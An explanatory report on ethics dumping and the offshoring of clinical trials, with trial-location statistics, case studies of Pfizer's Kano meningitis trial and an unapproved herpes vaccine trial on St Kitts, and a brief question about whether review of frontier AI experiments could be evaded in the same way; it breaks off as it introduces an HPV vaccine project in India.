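# Ethics dumping, the offshoring of clinical trials, and whether AI experiments could go the same way

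## What is ethics dumping, and who is supposed to review a clinical trial?

Ethics dumping is the practice of doing research abroad that would be ethically unacceptable at home. It may be deliberate or result from ignorance. The European Commission introduced the term in the 2010s, and most writing on it concerns research that institutions in rich countries do in poorer ones. Drug trials are a common example, but documented cases also include genetics research, animal experiments and social science.

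In a simple invented example of ethics dumping, a company has a new arthritis drug that damaged the liver at high doses in animal tests. The company asks an ethics committee in its home country, A, for permission to give a high dose to 30 healthy volunteers. The committee refuses to approve the trial until the company has done another six months of animal studies. The company does not want to wait, so it sends the same protocol (the written plan of a trial) to a hospital in country B. A committee of part-time members there reads it along with forty others and approves it within two weeks. Volunteers in country B now run a risk that the committee in country A thought was too high.

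### Where the term comes from

*Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, a European Commission call for proposals, defines ethics dumping as the export of research practices "that would not be accepted in Europe on ethical grounds". ("Third countries" are countries outside the European Union.) The call was part of Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020. The Commission was worried that European organisations were doing ethically sensitive research elsewhere without proper structures for compliance and follow-up. It budgeted €2.3 million for the topic in its *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2014–2015* (2013). *Ethics Dumping* (Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues, 2021) dates the phrase to 2014, but the Commission adopted the work programme a few weeks earlier, on 10 December 2013. Applicants to the call had to collect case studies and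 work towards a code of conduct. Such a code appeared in 2018 as the *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings*, since renamed the TRUST Code.

Concern about ethics dumping predates the term. In 2003 the European Group on Ethics, an EU advisory body, argued that the fundamental ethical rules for trials in industrialised countries should apply everywhere, as Times Higher Education's *European Group on Ethics calls for greater solidarity in research policy* reported at the time.

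The term "dumping" seems to come from commerce, as *Exportation of unethical practices to low and middle income countries in biomedical research* (Novoa-Heckel, Bernabe and Linares, 2017) points out. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) definition, a company dumps a product when it exports it at a lower price than it normally charges in its home market. For example, a steelmaker that charges €100 a unit at home and €70 abroad is dumping steel. *Anti-Dumping*, from the US Trade Representative's office, gives two further tests: whether the price is below the cost of production, or below the price the company charges in other export markets.

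The charge of dumping, in trade or in research, rests on a comparison between conduct at home and abroad. Prices make that comparison fairly easy in trade, but it is much harder in research, because often nobody submitted the trial to an ethics committee at home and one has to guess what the committee would have decided. The two kinds of dumping also differ in whom they harm. Cheap steel hurts rival producers in the importing country, while its buyers may well gain. In ethics dumping, the people at risk are usually the research participants, so shipping toxic waste to countries with weak environmental laws is arguably a closer parallel than cheap steel.

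### Deliberate and unintended dumping

*Equitable Research Partnerships* (2019), by Schroeder, Chatfield, Singh and colleagues, distinguishes two main causes of ethics dumping. Some researchers deliberately exploit people or resources in a poorer country because their own country would prohibit the work. Others engage in ethics dumping unintentionally because they know too little about the place or about the ethics of working there. Weak oversight in the host country makes both problems worse.

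A case from British neuroscience is a clear example of deliberate ethics dumping. In 2013 the British press reported that an academic at a UK university was running experiments on non-human primates in Nairobi, as part of work on stroke, spinal cord injury and motor neurone disease. The Nairobi facility used animals caught in the wild, which UK rules forbid. Schroeder and colleagues report in *Ethics Dumping* that the researcher himself accepted that the UK would not have allowed the research. Few researchers admit this, and without such an admission it is hard to establish why they moved the work.

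Ethics dumping can also be unintentional. Health researchers often want to study sex workers in Nairobi, for example in research on HIV. Sex work is illegal and heavily stigmatised in Kenya. A researcher from a more liberal country may not realise that a leaked list of names could expose participants to the police, or that being seen with a foreign research team can put someone at risk. This researcher has not gone abroad to escape a refusal and may have the best intentions. Schroeder and colleagues still count such failures as ethics dumping because ignorance does not reduce the harm.

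Some cases fall in between. *What is ethics dumping?*, an article in the magazine The Biologist, includes researchers who knowingly apply a lower standard abroad and believe they have a justification. They may not have moved the research to avoid a refusal. Deliberate evasion and blind spots need different remedies. A researcher who is dodging a rule can stop, and a funder or employer can punish one who does not. Blind spots call for training, careful planning and local partners with a real say, and even then some will persist.

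Nobody knows how common ethics dumping is. *Ethics Dumping*, by Schroeder and colleagues, analyses 28 cases, half from a published collection and half from a 2016 workshop in Mumbai. Each case had to involve a partner from a high-income country working in a low- or middle-income one, an activity that the partner's home country would have prohibited, severely restricted or considered unethical, and resulting harm or exploitation. Cases chosen this way show what ethics dumping looks like, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. The criteria are also narrower than the Commission's definition. If country B in the invented example were a rich country with a quicker committee, the arthritis trial would not meet these criteria, though it could still fit the Commission's definition.

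### Moving a trial is not the same as dumping it

Offshoring a trial is not in itself ethics dumping. Novoa-Heckel and colleagues list several reasons companies run trials abroad, including lower costs, faster recruitment, a large supply of patients not yet treated for the disease, and less rigorous ethics committees. Their table of "ethics dumping practices" even includes trials of antibiotics for diarrhoea in the north of Mexico in the 1990s, where the disease was more common, although they add that they are not calling every practice in the table unethical. The term is much less useful when applied this broadly, because testing a treatment where the disease is common is often sensible, and whether the trial treats its participants properly is a separate question.

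Ethics dumping is also different from regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where to do something in order to come under easier rules. Suppose the committee in country A would have approved the arthritis trial but needed four months, and the company chose country B because its committee needed only two weeks. The company moved because of the rules, but it did nothing that country A would have refused. Now suppose the company chose country B only because hospital beds are cheaper there, and the local committee overlooked the liver damage. That trial could be seriously unethical even though weak review had nothing to do with the choice of country. A company can also run an unethical trial in its own country.

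### How a drug trial passes through review

A new drug normally goes through three phases of testing in people before a company can sell it. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen volunteers, often healthy ones, and mainly tests safety and dose. The first of these studies is called the first-in-human trial. In phase 2, doctors give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients with the disease to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase 3 compares the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo in a much larger group, often thousands of patients in several countries. Companies sometimes merge phases to save time.

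The sponsor is the company, public agency or university that starts the trial and is responsible for it. It writes the protocol, pays for the work and chooses the investigators, the doctors in charge at each hospital. Many sponsors hire a contract research organisation, a firm that runs some or all of the trial for them. In the arthritis example, such a firm might find the hospital in country B, train its staff, handle the paperwork and collect the data, so that nobody from the sponsoring company ever meets a volunteer.

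A sponsor remains responsible for the tasks it delegates to a contractor, according to Sidley's *International Council Finalizes Modernized Global Good Clinical Practice Guideline* (2025), a law firm's summary of the current international standard. The sponsor must assess whether the contractor's services are suitable, and the contractor must report to the sponsor any incident that could affect participants' rights or the reliability of the results. It is less clear how closely the sponsor should watch the contractor. An expert in ACRP's *The Impact of ICH E6(R3) on GCP* (2025), an article from an association of clinical research professionals, says there is no universal method of oversight.

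Two bodies review the plan for a clinical trial before it begins. The national regulator examines the laboratory and animal data, the quality of the drug and the design of the trial. In the United States, the sponsor must first file an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); some countries have less demanding procedures. The second body is an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, whose members should be independent of the sponsor. They assess whether the likely benefits justify the risks, whether participants are chosen fairly, what happens if someone is injured, and whether the information for volunteers is honest and clear. They can demand changes or refuse the trial, but a refusal in one country does not bind a committee in another. Kenya, for instance, requires local approval for all research on humans or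 animals, whatever committees abroad have decided.

Each volunteer then has to give informed consent, which means agreeing freely to take part after learning what the trial involves, what could go wrong and that they may leave at any time. A signature is little evidence of informed consent if the person has misunderstood. Schroeder and colleagues describe a plan to test an Ebola vaccine on 200 adults and 200 children in an African country with no registered cases. The information for volunteers was five pages long and full of technical terms, and it led them to believe they would receive a vaccine rather than a candidate that might not work. The study was eventually put on hold after members of the public raised concerns. The volunteers' confusion is an example of what researchers call the therapeutic misconception, in which participants believe a trial is meant to treat them when its purpose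 is to learn about a drug. This misconception is probably more likely where a trial offers the only good medical care within reach.

Once the trial is running, the regulator can send inspectors. The FDA's *Clinical Trials and Human Subject Protection* describes a monitoring programme of on-site inspections and data audits. Inspectors can compare the hospital's records with the sponsor's data and check whether staff followed the protocol and obtained consent.

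The shared standard for running clinical trials is good clinical practice, or GCP. Its current version is the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025) from the ICH, an international council that harmonises the technical requirements for medicines. Investigators' duties include obtaining informed consent, following the protocol and communicating with the ethics committee, according to GaBI Online's *ICH adopts Good Clinical Practice guideline for clinical trials*. GCP has two limits that matter for trials abroad. First, the council only recommends the guideline to regulators, so its force depends on whether each country adopts and enforces it. Second, the full guideline applies only to trials of medicines whose results a sponsor intends to submit to a regulator, though its principles may apply to other trials of such products, according to CT Toolkit's *Summary of Key Changes in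 the ICH E6 (R3) Guidelines*. A doctor who tests a treatment with no plan to seek approval for it may therefore face fewer requirements.

### Where review can fail

In the worst case, no committee reviews the research at all. Most low- and middle-income countries legally require ethics review, so a complete gap in the law is less common than evasion or breakdown. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Liberia's national system for overseeing research was fragile, and some researchers took advantage of this to do unethical work. *Equitable Research Partnerships* describes a team that sought approval for a sensitive social science study after the fact. Chairs of Kenyan ethics committees have met foreign researchers who said they didn't need local approval because a committee in their home country had already approved the research.

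A committee may also exist but be unable to do its job. Many committees in poor countries are short of staff and money. Members without training may miss a danger in the animal data, and members whose hospital earns a fee for each participant have a reason to be less strict. Governments that want to attract trials may have a similar incentive. But the evidence is thinner than one might expect. Novoa-Heckel and colleagues say only that committees in less developed countries "might be less rigorous", and they offer no measurement. An overworked committee may be slow rather than lax.

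Approval covers a plan, and hospital staff may depart from it. They might enrol patients who are too ill, or collect signatures on consent forms without explaining the trial, especially if the sponsor rewards fast recruitment. If no inspector ever visits, the only people checking are the sponsor and its contractor, who both want the trial to finish.

The last weak point is the treatment of people injured in a trial, who need someone to complain to and someone to pay for their medical care. CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, lists research without insurance for harm as a form of ethics dumping. Participants who have legal rights may not know about them, and some assume that anyone from an international organisation has come to help. A sponsor that expects no complaints or claims has less reason to be careful.

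### Why the question has come up for AI

Some researchers and policymakers want an outside body to review risky frontier AI experiments before they begin, much as an ethics committee reviews a clinical trial. These experiments are training runs, tests or trial uses of the most capable models that could cause serious harm if they went wrong. If countries introduced such review separately, a developer refused in one country might take the experiment elsewhere, as the arthritis company did. The EU already asks applicants for research funding about both AI and work abroad. In a presentation on Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, Karatzas (2022) showed artificial intelligence as a new item on the programme's ethics checklist, alongside an item on non-EU countries. The checklist applies to projects seeking EU money, so a company that pays for its own experiments doesn't have to complete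 it.

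## How far have clinical trials moved, and to which countries?

Drug companies once ran most of their trials in North America and western Europe. From the 1990s they increasingly used hospitals in eastern Europe, Latin America and India, and China now leads the world in new trials by at least one count. The poorest countries have never had many trials. More precise figures are hard to give because organisations count different things.

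### Eastern Europe, Latin America and India

During the 1990s the number of doctors abroad who ran trials under US investigational new drug applications rose, and research spread to countries with little experience of it, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010). (The office is the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS.)

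Contract research organisations were central to this expansion. The anthropologist Petryna studied American ones in *Clinical Trials Offshored* (2007), and worked with regulators, health administrators and research doctors in eastern Europe and Latin America, which the industry regarded as growth regions. For her book *When Experiments Travel* (2009), she followed the business from corporate offices in the United States to research sites in Poland and Brazil. Trials there often gave patients medical care they could not otherwise have had, but Petryna worried that the industry had come to expect some failures to predict a drug's harms and exported this attitude along with the trials. Her fieldwork helps explain how the business operated, but it can't show how many trials moved.

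The best-known early figures come from an analysis by Fabio Thiers, Anthony Sinskey and Ernst Berndt, reported by the trade publication Outsourcing-Pharma (2008). Eastern Europe, Latin America, Asia, the Middle East and Africa together had 17% of the sites then recruiting patients, and no country in these regions had as much as 2%. The number of sites in India and China was growing quickly, but from almost nothing, and eastern Europe and Latin America each still had more sites than Asia.

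Counts of patients suggested a bigger shift. According to industry figures relayed by KFF, a US health policy organisation, North America's share of trial patients fell from 53% in 2002 to 32% in 2008, while Asia-Pacific's rose from 6% to 11% and Europe's from 14% to 17%. These figures deserve little weight because KFF took them from a Reuters story about a consultancy's report, and the three regions together account for only 60% of patients in 2008.

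### The inspector general's report of 2010

The Office of Inspector General had much better data. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must send the FDA a marketing application with its trial results. The office examined every application with clinical data that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of the 121 with enough information, 97 (80%) included data from at least one foreign site, and ten of those relied only on foreign data. In the trials with complete records, 78% of participants and 54% of sites were outside the United States.

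A single trial in Sweden raised the foreign share of participants from about 69% to 78%. It enrolled almost 83,000 of the roughly 300,000 participants and tested a biologic. Biologics are medicines made from living material, and they include vaccines. For ordinary drugs, the foreign share was 57%.

Most of this research was in rich countries. Western Europe had 58% of the foreign participants and 60% of the foreign sites. Central and South America had 26% of the foreign participants but only 7% of the sites, because some sites there were very large. One in Honduras enrolled 4,195 people. India and China together had less than 1% of the participants in the drug trials, while Germany had almost 8%. But trials take years to appear in an approved application, so the report probably missed much of the recent growth in Asia.

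The FDA inspected very few of the sites:

| Location of sites | Sites | Inspections | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,459 | 102 | 1.9% |
| Abroad | 6,485 | 45 | 0.7% |

Inspectors went to 20 of the 72 countries involved. They did not visit any sites in Peru, which had 13,628 participants, the fourth-largest number of any country. The HHS Office of Inspector General also reported that the FDA was 16 times more likely to inspect a domestic site than a foreign one. That figure is not directly comparable with the gap in the table, because it is an odds ratio that compares whole countries within a trial. The American part of a trial tends to have many sites, so it is more likely to get at least one visit.

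FDA inspectors usually had a week for a foreign visit, including travel, and often needed visas and translators. They did most inspections after the company had applied to sell the product, too late to protect the trial's participants. Local ethics committees and regulators may have checked sites that the FDA never visited, but the regulators did not have to share their findings. If a trial took place entirely abroad, the sponsor did not need to file an investigational new drug application, so the FDA might not learn of the trial until it received the results.

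The report covers one year of successful applications, so it omits products that failed and trials for companies that never sought US approval. The records were also poor, and the FDA could not find any part of eight applications. As evidence that foreign trials would keep growing, the office cited an FDA database in which the foreign share of investigators had more than doubled between 1998 and 2008. Applied Clinical Trials' *Are Clinical Trials Becoming More Global* calls this database "seriously limited" and recommends the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov instead.

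### From the United States to other rich countries, and then to China

*Global migration of clinical research during the era of trial registration* (Drain, Parker and colleagues, 2018) used that registry to locate 784,585 trial sites that operated between 2006 and 2012. The US share of sites fell from 52% to 43%. The share in other rich members of the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy countries, rose from 33% to 40%, a gain equal to most of the US loss. The share in lower-middle-income countries, which then included China, rose from 2% to 4%. Poorer and middle-income countries had 19% of the sites for late (phase 3) trials and 6% of those for early (phase 1) trials.

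The number of sites in China grew by about 25% a year over this period. But when Drain and colleagues weighted each site by the years it operated, China still accounted for less than half a percent of the world's research activity.

China's share of new cancer trials rose from 25% in 2016 to 55% in 2025, while the US share fell from 27% to 14%, according to Clinical Trials Arena (2026). So far in 2026, China has 42% and the US 20%, but these figures are too preliminary to show a reversal. China's share is lower across all diseases, at a third of the phase 1 to 3 trials that began in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Clinical Trials Day 2026* (Kartal Allen, 2026). Both articles use data from the company GlobalData, so they don't confirm each other independently.

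Offshoring probably accounts for a good deal less of this growth than the percentages suggest, because Chinese companies and universities start many of these trials themselves. Two universities, Sun Yat-sen and Fudan, are now among the world's largest sponsors of cancer research.

A country's share can also fall while its research grows. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas* cites a study of early-stage drug programmes by country of origin. Between 2015 and 2024, the US share fell from 48.2% to 37.4% and China's rose from 8.0% to 32.3%. But the world total rose from 10,417 programmes to 18,999, so the number of American programmes increased by about 40%, from roughly 5,000 to 7,100. China accounted for most of the increase in the world total.

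### Why the counts conflict

India is the best example of the conflicting claims. ThePrint's *How can India go from manufacturing medicines to discovering them* (2026) gives its share of the world's clinical trials as 1.4%, but a figure of about 8% also circulates. Bhatt writes in the BMJ, a British medical journal, that India has overtaken the United States as a "go-to" for clinical trials.

These claims may not contradict each other, because there are several ways to count a trial. Suppose there are only two trials in the world. In the first, a hospital in Mumbai tests a breathing exercise on 60 people at one site. In the second, a company tests a heart drug on 10,000 people at 500 sites, including 20 sites in India with 1,500 participants and 300 sites in the United States with 3,000 participants. India leads by number of trials, because it hosts both and the United States hosts only one.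 But the United States has about 60% of the sites and 30% of the participants, while India has about 4% of the sites and 16% of the participants.

Registrations and trial starts can differ too. If the Mumbai hospital registers its study but never recruits anyone, the study counts as a registration but not as a start. A count of registrations also gives a student's thesis the same weight as a vaccine trial with 20,000 participants. ThePrint cites an audit of India's national registry in which about a quarter of 3,855 academic studies were postgraduate theses.

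Even within ThePrint's article, India's share depends on the measure. Gagandeep Kang of the Gates Foundation says that India registered 2,260 of the world's 51,755 phase 1 trials between 1999 and 2022 (4.4%), but that only 220 Indian trials between 2008 and 2022 were genuine first-in-human studies. Bhatt's claim could therefore be true of registrations but false of sites, participants or early drug research. The 1.4% figure is also hard to interpret because ThePrint does not explain what it counts.

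The most recent figures for China, the United States and India are as follows:

| Measure | Period | Share of world total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phase 1 to 3 trials, all diseases | January to March 2026 | China about 33% | Kartal Allen |
| New cancer trials | 2025 | China 55%, United States 14% | Clinical Trials Arena |
| Early-stage drug programmes, by country of origin | 2024 | United States 37.4%, China 32.3% | Worst Pills, Best Pills |
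| Clinical trials, measure unstated | Article from 2026 | India 1.4% | ThePrint |

None of these figures is a count of sites or participants. This is a serious gap in studying ethics dumping, because the number of people at risk matters more than the number of trials. A country could have the most new trials in the world and still have fewer participants than a country with a few very large ones.

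### The poorest countries get few trials

The poorest countries generally host few clinical trials. In the data from Drain and colleagues, 46 low-income countries had more than a third of the world's population but about 1% of trial sites. Per person, the United States had around 270 times as much trial activity as these countries. The poorest countries' share was probably even lower than 1%, because Drain and colleagues used the World Bank's 2006 classification, which still counted India as low-income. The number of sites in low-income countries grew by an estimated 0.8% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no growth.

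More recent evidence also shows that few trials in leading journals take place in Africa. In *African Representation in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), Gaye, Morsy and colleagues reviewed 2,472 trials published between 2019 and 2024 in five leading general medical journals and three heart journals. (Randomised trials assign participants to treatments by chance.) Of the 2,138 trials in the general journals, 83 (3.9%) took place only in Africa and 195 (9.1%) had at least one African site, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Africa Remains Significantly Underrepresented in Clinical Trials* (2026). Of the 334 trials in the heart journals, two took place only in Africa.

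Africa has about 19% of the world's people and a quarter of its burden of disease, according to Gaye's *The Bias in Medical Research* (allAfrica, 2026). Nearly 76% of the trials run only in Africa concerned infectious diseases. South Africa, one of the continent's richer countries, accounted for over 62% of the African trials, while central Africa, with more than 180 million people, accounted for less than 3%. Gaye suggests that South Africa benefits from decades of investment, experienced trial units and stronger research governance. Companies need laboratories, trained staff and reliable records to run a trial, and the poorest countries often lack all of these.

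Because leading journals favour large, well-funded studies, the review may miss small trials in Lagos or Kinshasa that were published elsewhere or not at all. It is therefore better evidence of which countries' patients shape medical practice than of how many trials take place in Africa. But *Cancer Clinical Trials in Africa* also suggests that the continent has few trials, citing an estimate of only 2% of the world total.

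National figures don't show which people in a country take part in trials. Brazil and Poland are much richer than Malawi, but a hospital in São Paulo may still recruit mainly from poor neighbourhoods, so sponsors can avoid the poorest countries and still depend on poor patients. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need data on participants' incomes and their access to ordinary care, which trial registries don't normally collect.

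## What happened when trials abroad escaped proper review?

Individual cases are better evidence of how sponsors treated participants than trial counts, which don't measure it. Three of the best-known cases come from Nigeria, St Kitts and India. All three became scandals, so they are not typical of trials abroad. They also differ from trials that committees properly approved but whose comparison group received less care than the sponsor's own country would have required.

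### Pfizer's meningitis trial in Kano

In 1996 Nigeria had one of the worst meningitis epidemics in its history, with about 110,000 cases and 11,700 deaths, according to *We are not guinea pigs* (Archibong and Annan, 2021). Bacterial meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain, is especially dangerous in children. The charity Doctors Without Borders was treating patients at the Infectious Disease Hospital in the northern city of Kano with chloramphenicol, a cheap antibiotic that the World Health Organization recommended.

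The American drug company Pfizer was then developing a new antibiotic, trovafloxacin (Trovan). Within six weeks of hearing about the epidemic, it had a plan to test an oral form on children in Kano, according to *Informed consent* (2013), a journal article on drug companies' obligations abroad. An oral drug would have been useful because injections are painful and hard to give safely in an epidemic. Pfizer's team arrived in early April, set up beside Doctors Without Borders and left after about two weeks. Doctors Without Borders argues in *Pfizer Falsely Claims MSF Involvement in the Company's Unethical 1996 Drug Trials* that the emergency called for treatments known to work, not an experiment.

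The official principal investigator was a local doctor, Abdulhamid Isa Dutse. After the trial became public, the health minister appointed a panel of Nigerian medical experts, which found that Pfizer's American office controlled the trial and that Dutse was in charge "only by name". The government never published the panel's report, but the Washington Post obtained a copy in 2006, and Deseret News reprinted the Post's story as *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial*.

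Pfizer did have some official letters. *Trovan, Kano State Civil Case*, Pfizer's 2007 summary of its legal defence, cites one from Nigeria's drug agency, dated 20 March 1996, confirming that investigators could legally use the drug. It also cites one from Kano's health ministry allowing Pfizer's staff "to participate in treating patients at our hospitals", though the quoted words concern treatment, not research. The drug agency's former director told the panel that his agency had been unaware of the experiment, which is hard to reconcile with its letter.

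No ethics committee reviewed the trial. Dutse admitted to the panel that he wrote a letter of approval afterwards and backdated it to 28 March 1996, about a week before the trial began. The hospital whose committee had supposedly approved it had no ethics committee at the time. Pfizer submitted the letter to the FDA, which requires evidence of prior ethics review when sponsors use foreign research to seek approval of a drug. The company later called the letter "incorrect", expressed regret and said it had believed at the time that everyone had followed proper procedure. In the Kano lawsuit it added that Nigerian law did not require ethics approval. If this is correct, the American requirement was the main safeguard, and a forged letter was enough to get round it.

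The trial enrolled about 200 children aged between three months and 18 years. Pfizer assigned them at random to five days of either Trovan or ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic for meningitis. Pfizer had already given Trovan to about 5,000 patients, and to children in two dosing studies. But the panel concluded that apparently no child with meningitis had ever received the oral form.

The ceftriaxone dose is also in dispute. Children first received 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, then 33 in later doses. The families' lawyers alleged that Pfizer gave a third of the recommended dose to make Trovan look better. Pfizer replied that it had reduced the later doses because the injections hurt, and that the lower dose was still about 620 times the level needed to kill the bacteria. It also pointed to a 2003 study, sponsored by Doctors Without Borders, in which a smaller total dose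 worked.

Pfizer says that Nigerian nurses explained the trial to parents in Hausa, the local language, and obtained their spoken consent. Many parents say nobody told them it was an experiment. According to the US Department of Justice's 2010 *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the families also alleged in court that Pfizer's staff did not mention the free standard treatment available at the same hospital. The panel found no records showing that parents knew about the experiment. Spoken consent can be valid, particularly where many parents can't read, but it is almost impossible to check later without a witness or a written record. Parents of gravely ill children are also likely to have the therapeutic misconception, even if they heard an explanation.

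It is less clear whether Pfizer chose Kano to avoid review. The epidemic was a good reason to go there, and Pfizer says it was about to start meningitis trials in children in other countries too. The trial still fits the definition of ethics dumping in one respect, because neither the United States nor the EU would have accepted a drug trial in sick children without ethics review.

### What the deaths in Kano show about the drug

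Eleven children died during the trial. News reports often imply that all of them had taken Trovan, as BBC's *Pfizer* does, but six had received ceftriaxone. The figures by group come from The ICIR's *Pfizer Kano Trial*, a 2020 article from a Nigerian centre for investigative journalism:

| Treatment | Children | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trovan | 99 | 5 | 5.1% |
| Ceftriaxone | 101 | 6 | 5.9% |

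The trial was much too small to show that this difference was more than chance. A rough 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a death rate about 7 percentage points lower on Trovan to one about 5 points higher.

Pfizer claims that Trovan "helped save lives" because over 94% of the children who took it survived, compared with under 90% of patients in the epidemic as a whole. This comparison is weak because the children in the trial had all reached a hospital and received antibiotics, and those on ceftriaxone survived at about the same rate. If the ceftriaxone dose was too low, the similar survival rates would not even show that Trovan was as good as proper treatment.

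The deaths do not show that Trovan killed anyone either, because meningitis often kills children who receive good care and can leave survivors deaf, paralysed or brain-damaged. Even SOMO's *Pfizer should make ethics a priority*, an article from a Dutch group critical of the company, accepts that nobody has proved a direct link between the trial and the deaths or disabilities.

The trial may still have harmed individual children. The panel described a 10-year-old girl, known only as Patient 0069, who received Trovan for three days while her condition worsened. She died without receiving any other antibiotic. The panel said that departures from the protocol had compromised her care and another child's. A doctor whose only aim was to treat her would probably have tried a different antibiotic, though it might not have saved her.

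Pfizer examined the children who returned four weeks after the trial and reported no unusual side effects. The follow-up was short and missed any child who didn't come back. The FDA approved Trovan for adults in 1997 but severely restricted its use in 1999 after reports of liver damage and deaths. Those reports are a good reason for caution about the drug, but they aren't evidence of what killed the children in Kano.

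### Lawsuits and compensation

The trial received little attention until the Washington Post wrote about it in December 2000. The following year the FDA opened a criminal inquiry, according to a source quoted in *Pfizer Experiment Spurs Criminal Probe* (Stephens, 2001). A group of Nigerians sued Pfizer in a federal court in Kano in 2001 but withdrew the suit after long delays.

Other families sued in the United States in 2001 and 2002 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over certain violations of international law. A judge dismissed both suits in 2005. He found that the international codes and treaties the families cited did not give them a right to sue, and that Nigeria would in any case be a more suitable place to hear the dispute.

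An appeals court revived the suits in January 2009. The majority held that the ban on medical experiments without consent was universal and specific enough to enforce, and that Pfizer could be liable if it had acted together with the Nigerian government. Judge Wesley, dissenting, called such experiments deplorable but argued that international law did not prohibit private companies from carrying them out, and that the families had not shown that Pfizer acted with the authority of the state. The US Supreme Court left the appeals court's decision in place in *Pfizer Inc. v. Abdullahi* (2010). No American court decided whether the families' account was true.

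These arguments were awkward for both sides. The families needed to show that Nigerian officials had taken part in the trial. But JURIST's *Pfizer reaches settlement with Nigeria state in drug testing lawsuit* (2009) reported that Nigeria's federal government and Kano State had sued Pfizer in 2007, alleging that it had acted without the government's authorisation. Pfizer emphasised official approval in Nigeria but argued in the United States that officials had no role in any testing without consent. Both claims could be true, since officials can approve a trial without knowing how its staff will treat parents.

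Kano State and Nigeria's federal government together demanded about $8.5 billion from Pfizer. In July 2009 Kano settled for up to $75 million: as much as $35 million for a participants' fund, $30 million for health projects in the state and $10 million for the state's legal costs. Pfizer denied any wrongdoing. According to the parties' joint statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pfizer Settles Lawsuits Over Drug Trials on Children in Nigeria*, the plaintiffs in the American lawsuits settled in 2011 on confidential terms and joined the same fund, which ended the litigation in both countries.

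Deciding whom to pay was difficult because Pfizer had recorded the children by their initials, and the fund received more than 500 claims for a trial of 200 children. It used DNA tests to check the claims. In August 2011, the first four families, all of whom had lost a child, received $175,000 each. *Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial* (Lenzer, 2011), in the BMJ, reported that some families and a prominent American ethicist criticised the settlement.

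Most other claimants waited until 2016, twenty years after the trial. The ICIR found agreements that gave $20,000 each to members of an established victims' group and $7,000 each to people who had responded to radio announcements. If all 523 people in the two groups received these amounts, the total was about $6 million. In a 2015 email, a lawyer for Kano State proposed $10.6 million for legal costs.

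The ICIR also interviewed three people who said they had taken part and had never received any money. One was away at school in another state when the fund was taking claims, and officials later told him he was too late. Pfizer replied that the fund had paid everyone whose claim it could verify. The ICIR's article repeatedly calls the antibiotic a vaccine, so its medical claims need particular care, but its account of the payments relies partly on documents.

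### The effect on vaccination in Nigeria

The scandal seems to have harmed children outside the trial. In 2003 Muslim religious leaders in five northern states organised a boycott of polio vaccination that lasted more than a year. Rumours were spreading that the vaccine caused infertility or HIV, and some supporters of the boycott mentioned the Pfizer trial when interviewers asked why they supported it.

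Archibong and Annan used national surveys of mothers to estimate the effect on routine vaccination. They compared children born before the 1996 trial with children born after the Post's investigation, and measured how the vaccination gap between Muslim and non-Muslim families changed. For example, if coverage had risen by 10 percentage points among non-Muslims and by 1 among Muslims, the estimated effect would be a fall of 9 points. They found falls of 9.1 points for tuberculosis vaccination, 8.9 for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, 8.6 for measles and 5.1 for polio.

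Archibong and Annan's method assumes that coverage would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups. This is harder to check because the surveys had no data on children born between 1991 and 1997. The estimates also combine the effect of the news with that of the later preaching and boycotts. But the researchers allowed for changes over time within each state, and they found no similar fall in mothers' use of other health care, which makes a general decline in services for Muslim families a less likely explanation.

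### The herpes vaccine trial on St Kitts

In 2016 William Halford, a researcher at Southern Illinois University, tested a herpes vaccine on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. He ran the trial through Rational Vaccines, a company he co-founded. The vaccine contained a live, weakened form of the virus that causes genital herpes, and Halford hoped it would reduce outbreaks in people who already had the disease.

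No ethics committee had approved the trial, and Halford had not filed an investigational new drug application with the FDA. Kaiser Health News, an American news service, revealed the trial in August 2017. The government of St Kitts and Nevis then announced that nobody had approached its health authorities about it either, whereas Pfizer could cite letters from officials for its trial in Kano.

Twenty people with herpes took part, most of them Americans who flew to the island several times for injections. This is strong evidence that Halford went abroad to avoid review. Easier recruitment can't explain his choice, because most of his patients came from the United States, where genital herpes is common and where he had his laboratory, in Illinois. He had also disregarded review before the St Kitts trial. Kaiser Health News reported that in 2013 he injected people with an earlier version of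 the vaccine in hotel rooms near his university.

Halford claimed that the vaccine had helped most participants, but a trial of twenty people without independent monitoring can't establish this. Herpes outbreaks come and go, and people who have travelled a long way for a treatment may be inclined to believe it works. Some of the people he injected later reported side effects and sued the company. Their claims are allegations, and without proper safety records it is hard to tell whether the vaccine caused the side effects.

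Halford died of cancer in June 2017, before the story broke. Rational Vaccines defended the precautions he had taken and said it would seek regulatory approval for future trials. The university at first denied responsibility for the St Kitts trial, but an internal review later found serious breaches of research rules. Kaiser Health News reported in 2018 that the FDA had opened a criminal investigation.

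The World Bank classes St Kitts and Nevis as high-income, so the case doesn't meet Schroeder and colleagues' criteria. But it fits the European Commission's broader definition of ethics dumping, and few other cases show the motive so clearly.

### The HPV vaccine project in India

In 2009 PATH, an American health non-profit, began a project in the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat to vaccinate girls against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. It worked with the state governments and the Indian Council of Medical Research, a public research body. The Gates Foundation paid for the project, and the drug companies Merck and GSK donated the vaccines.

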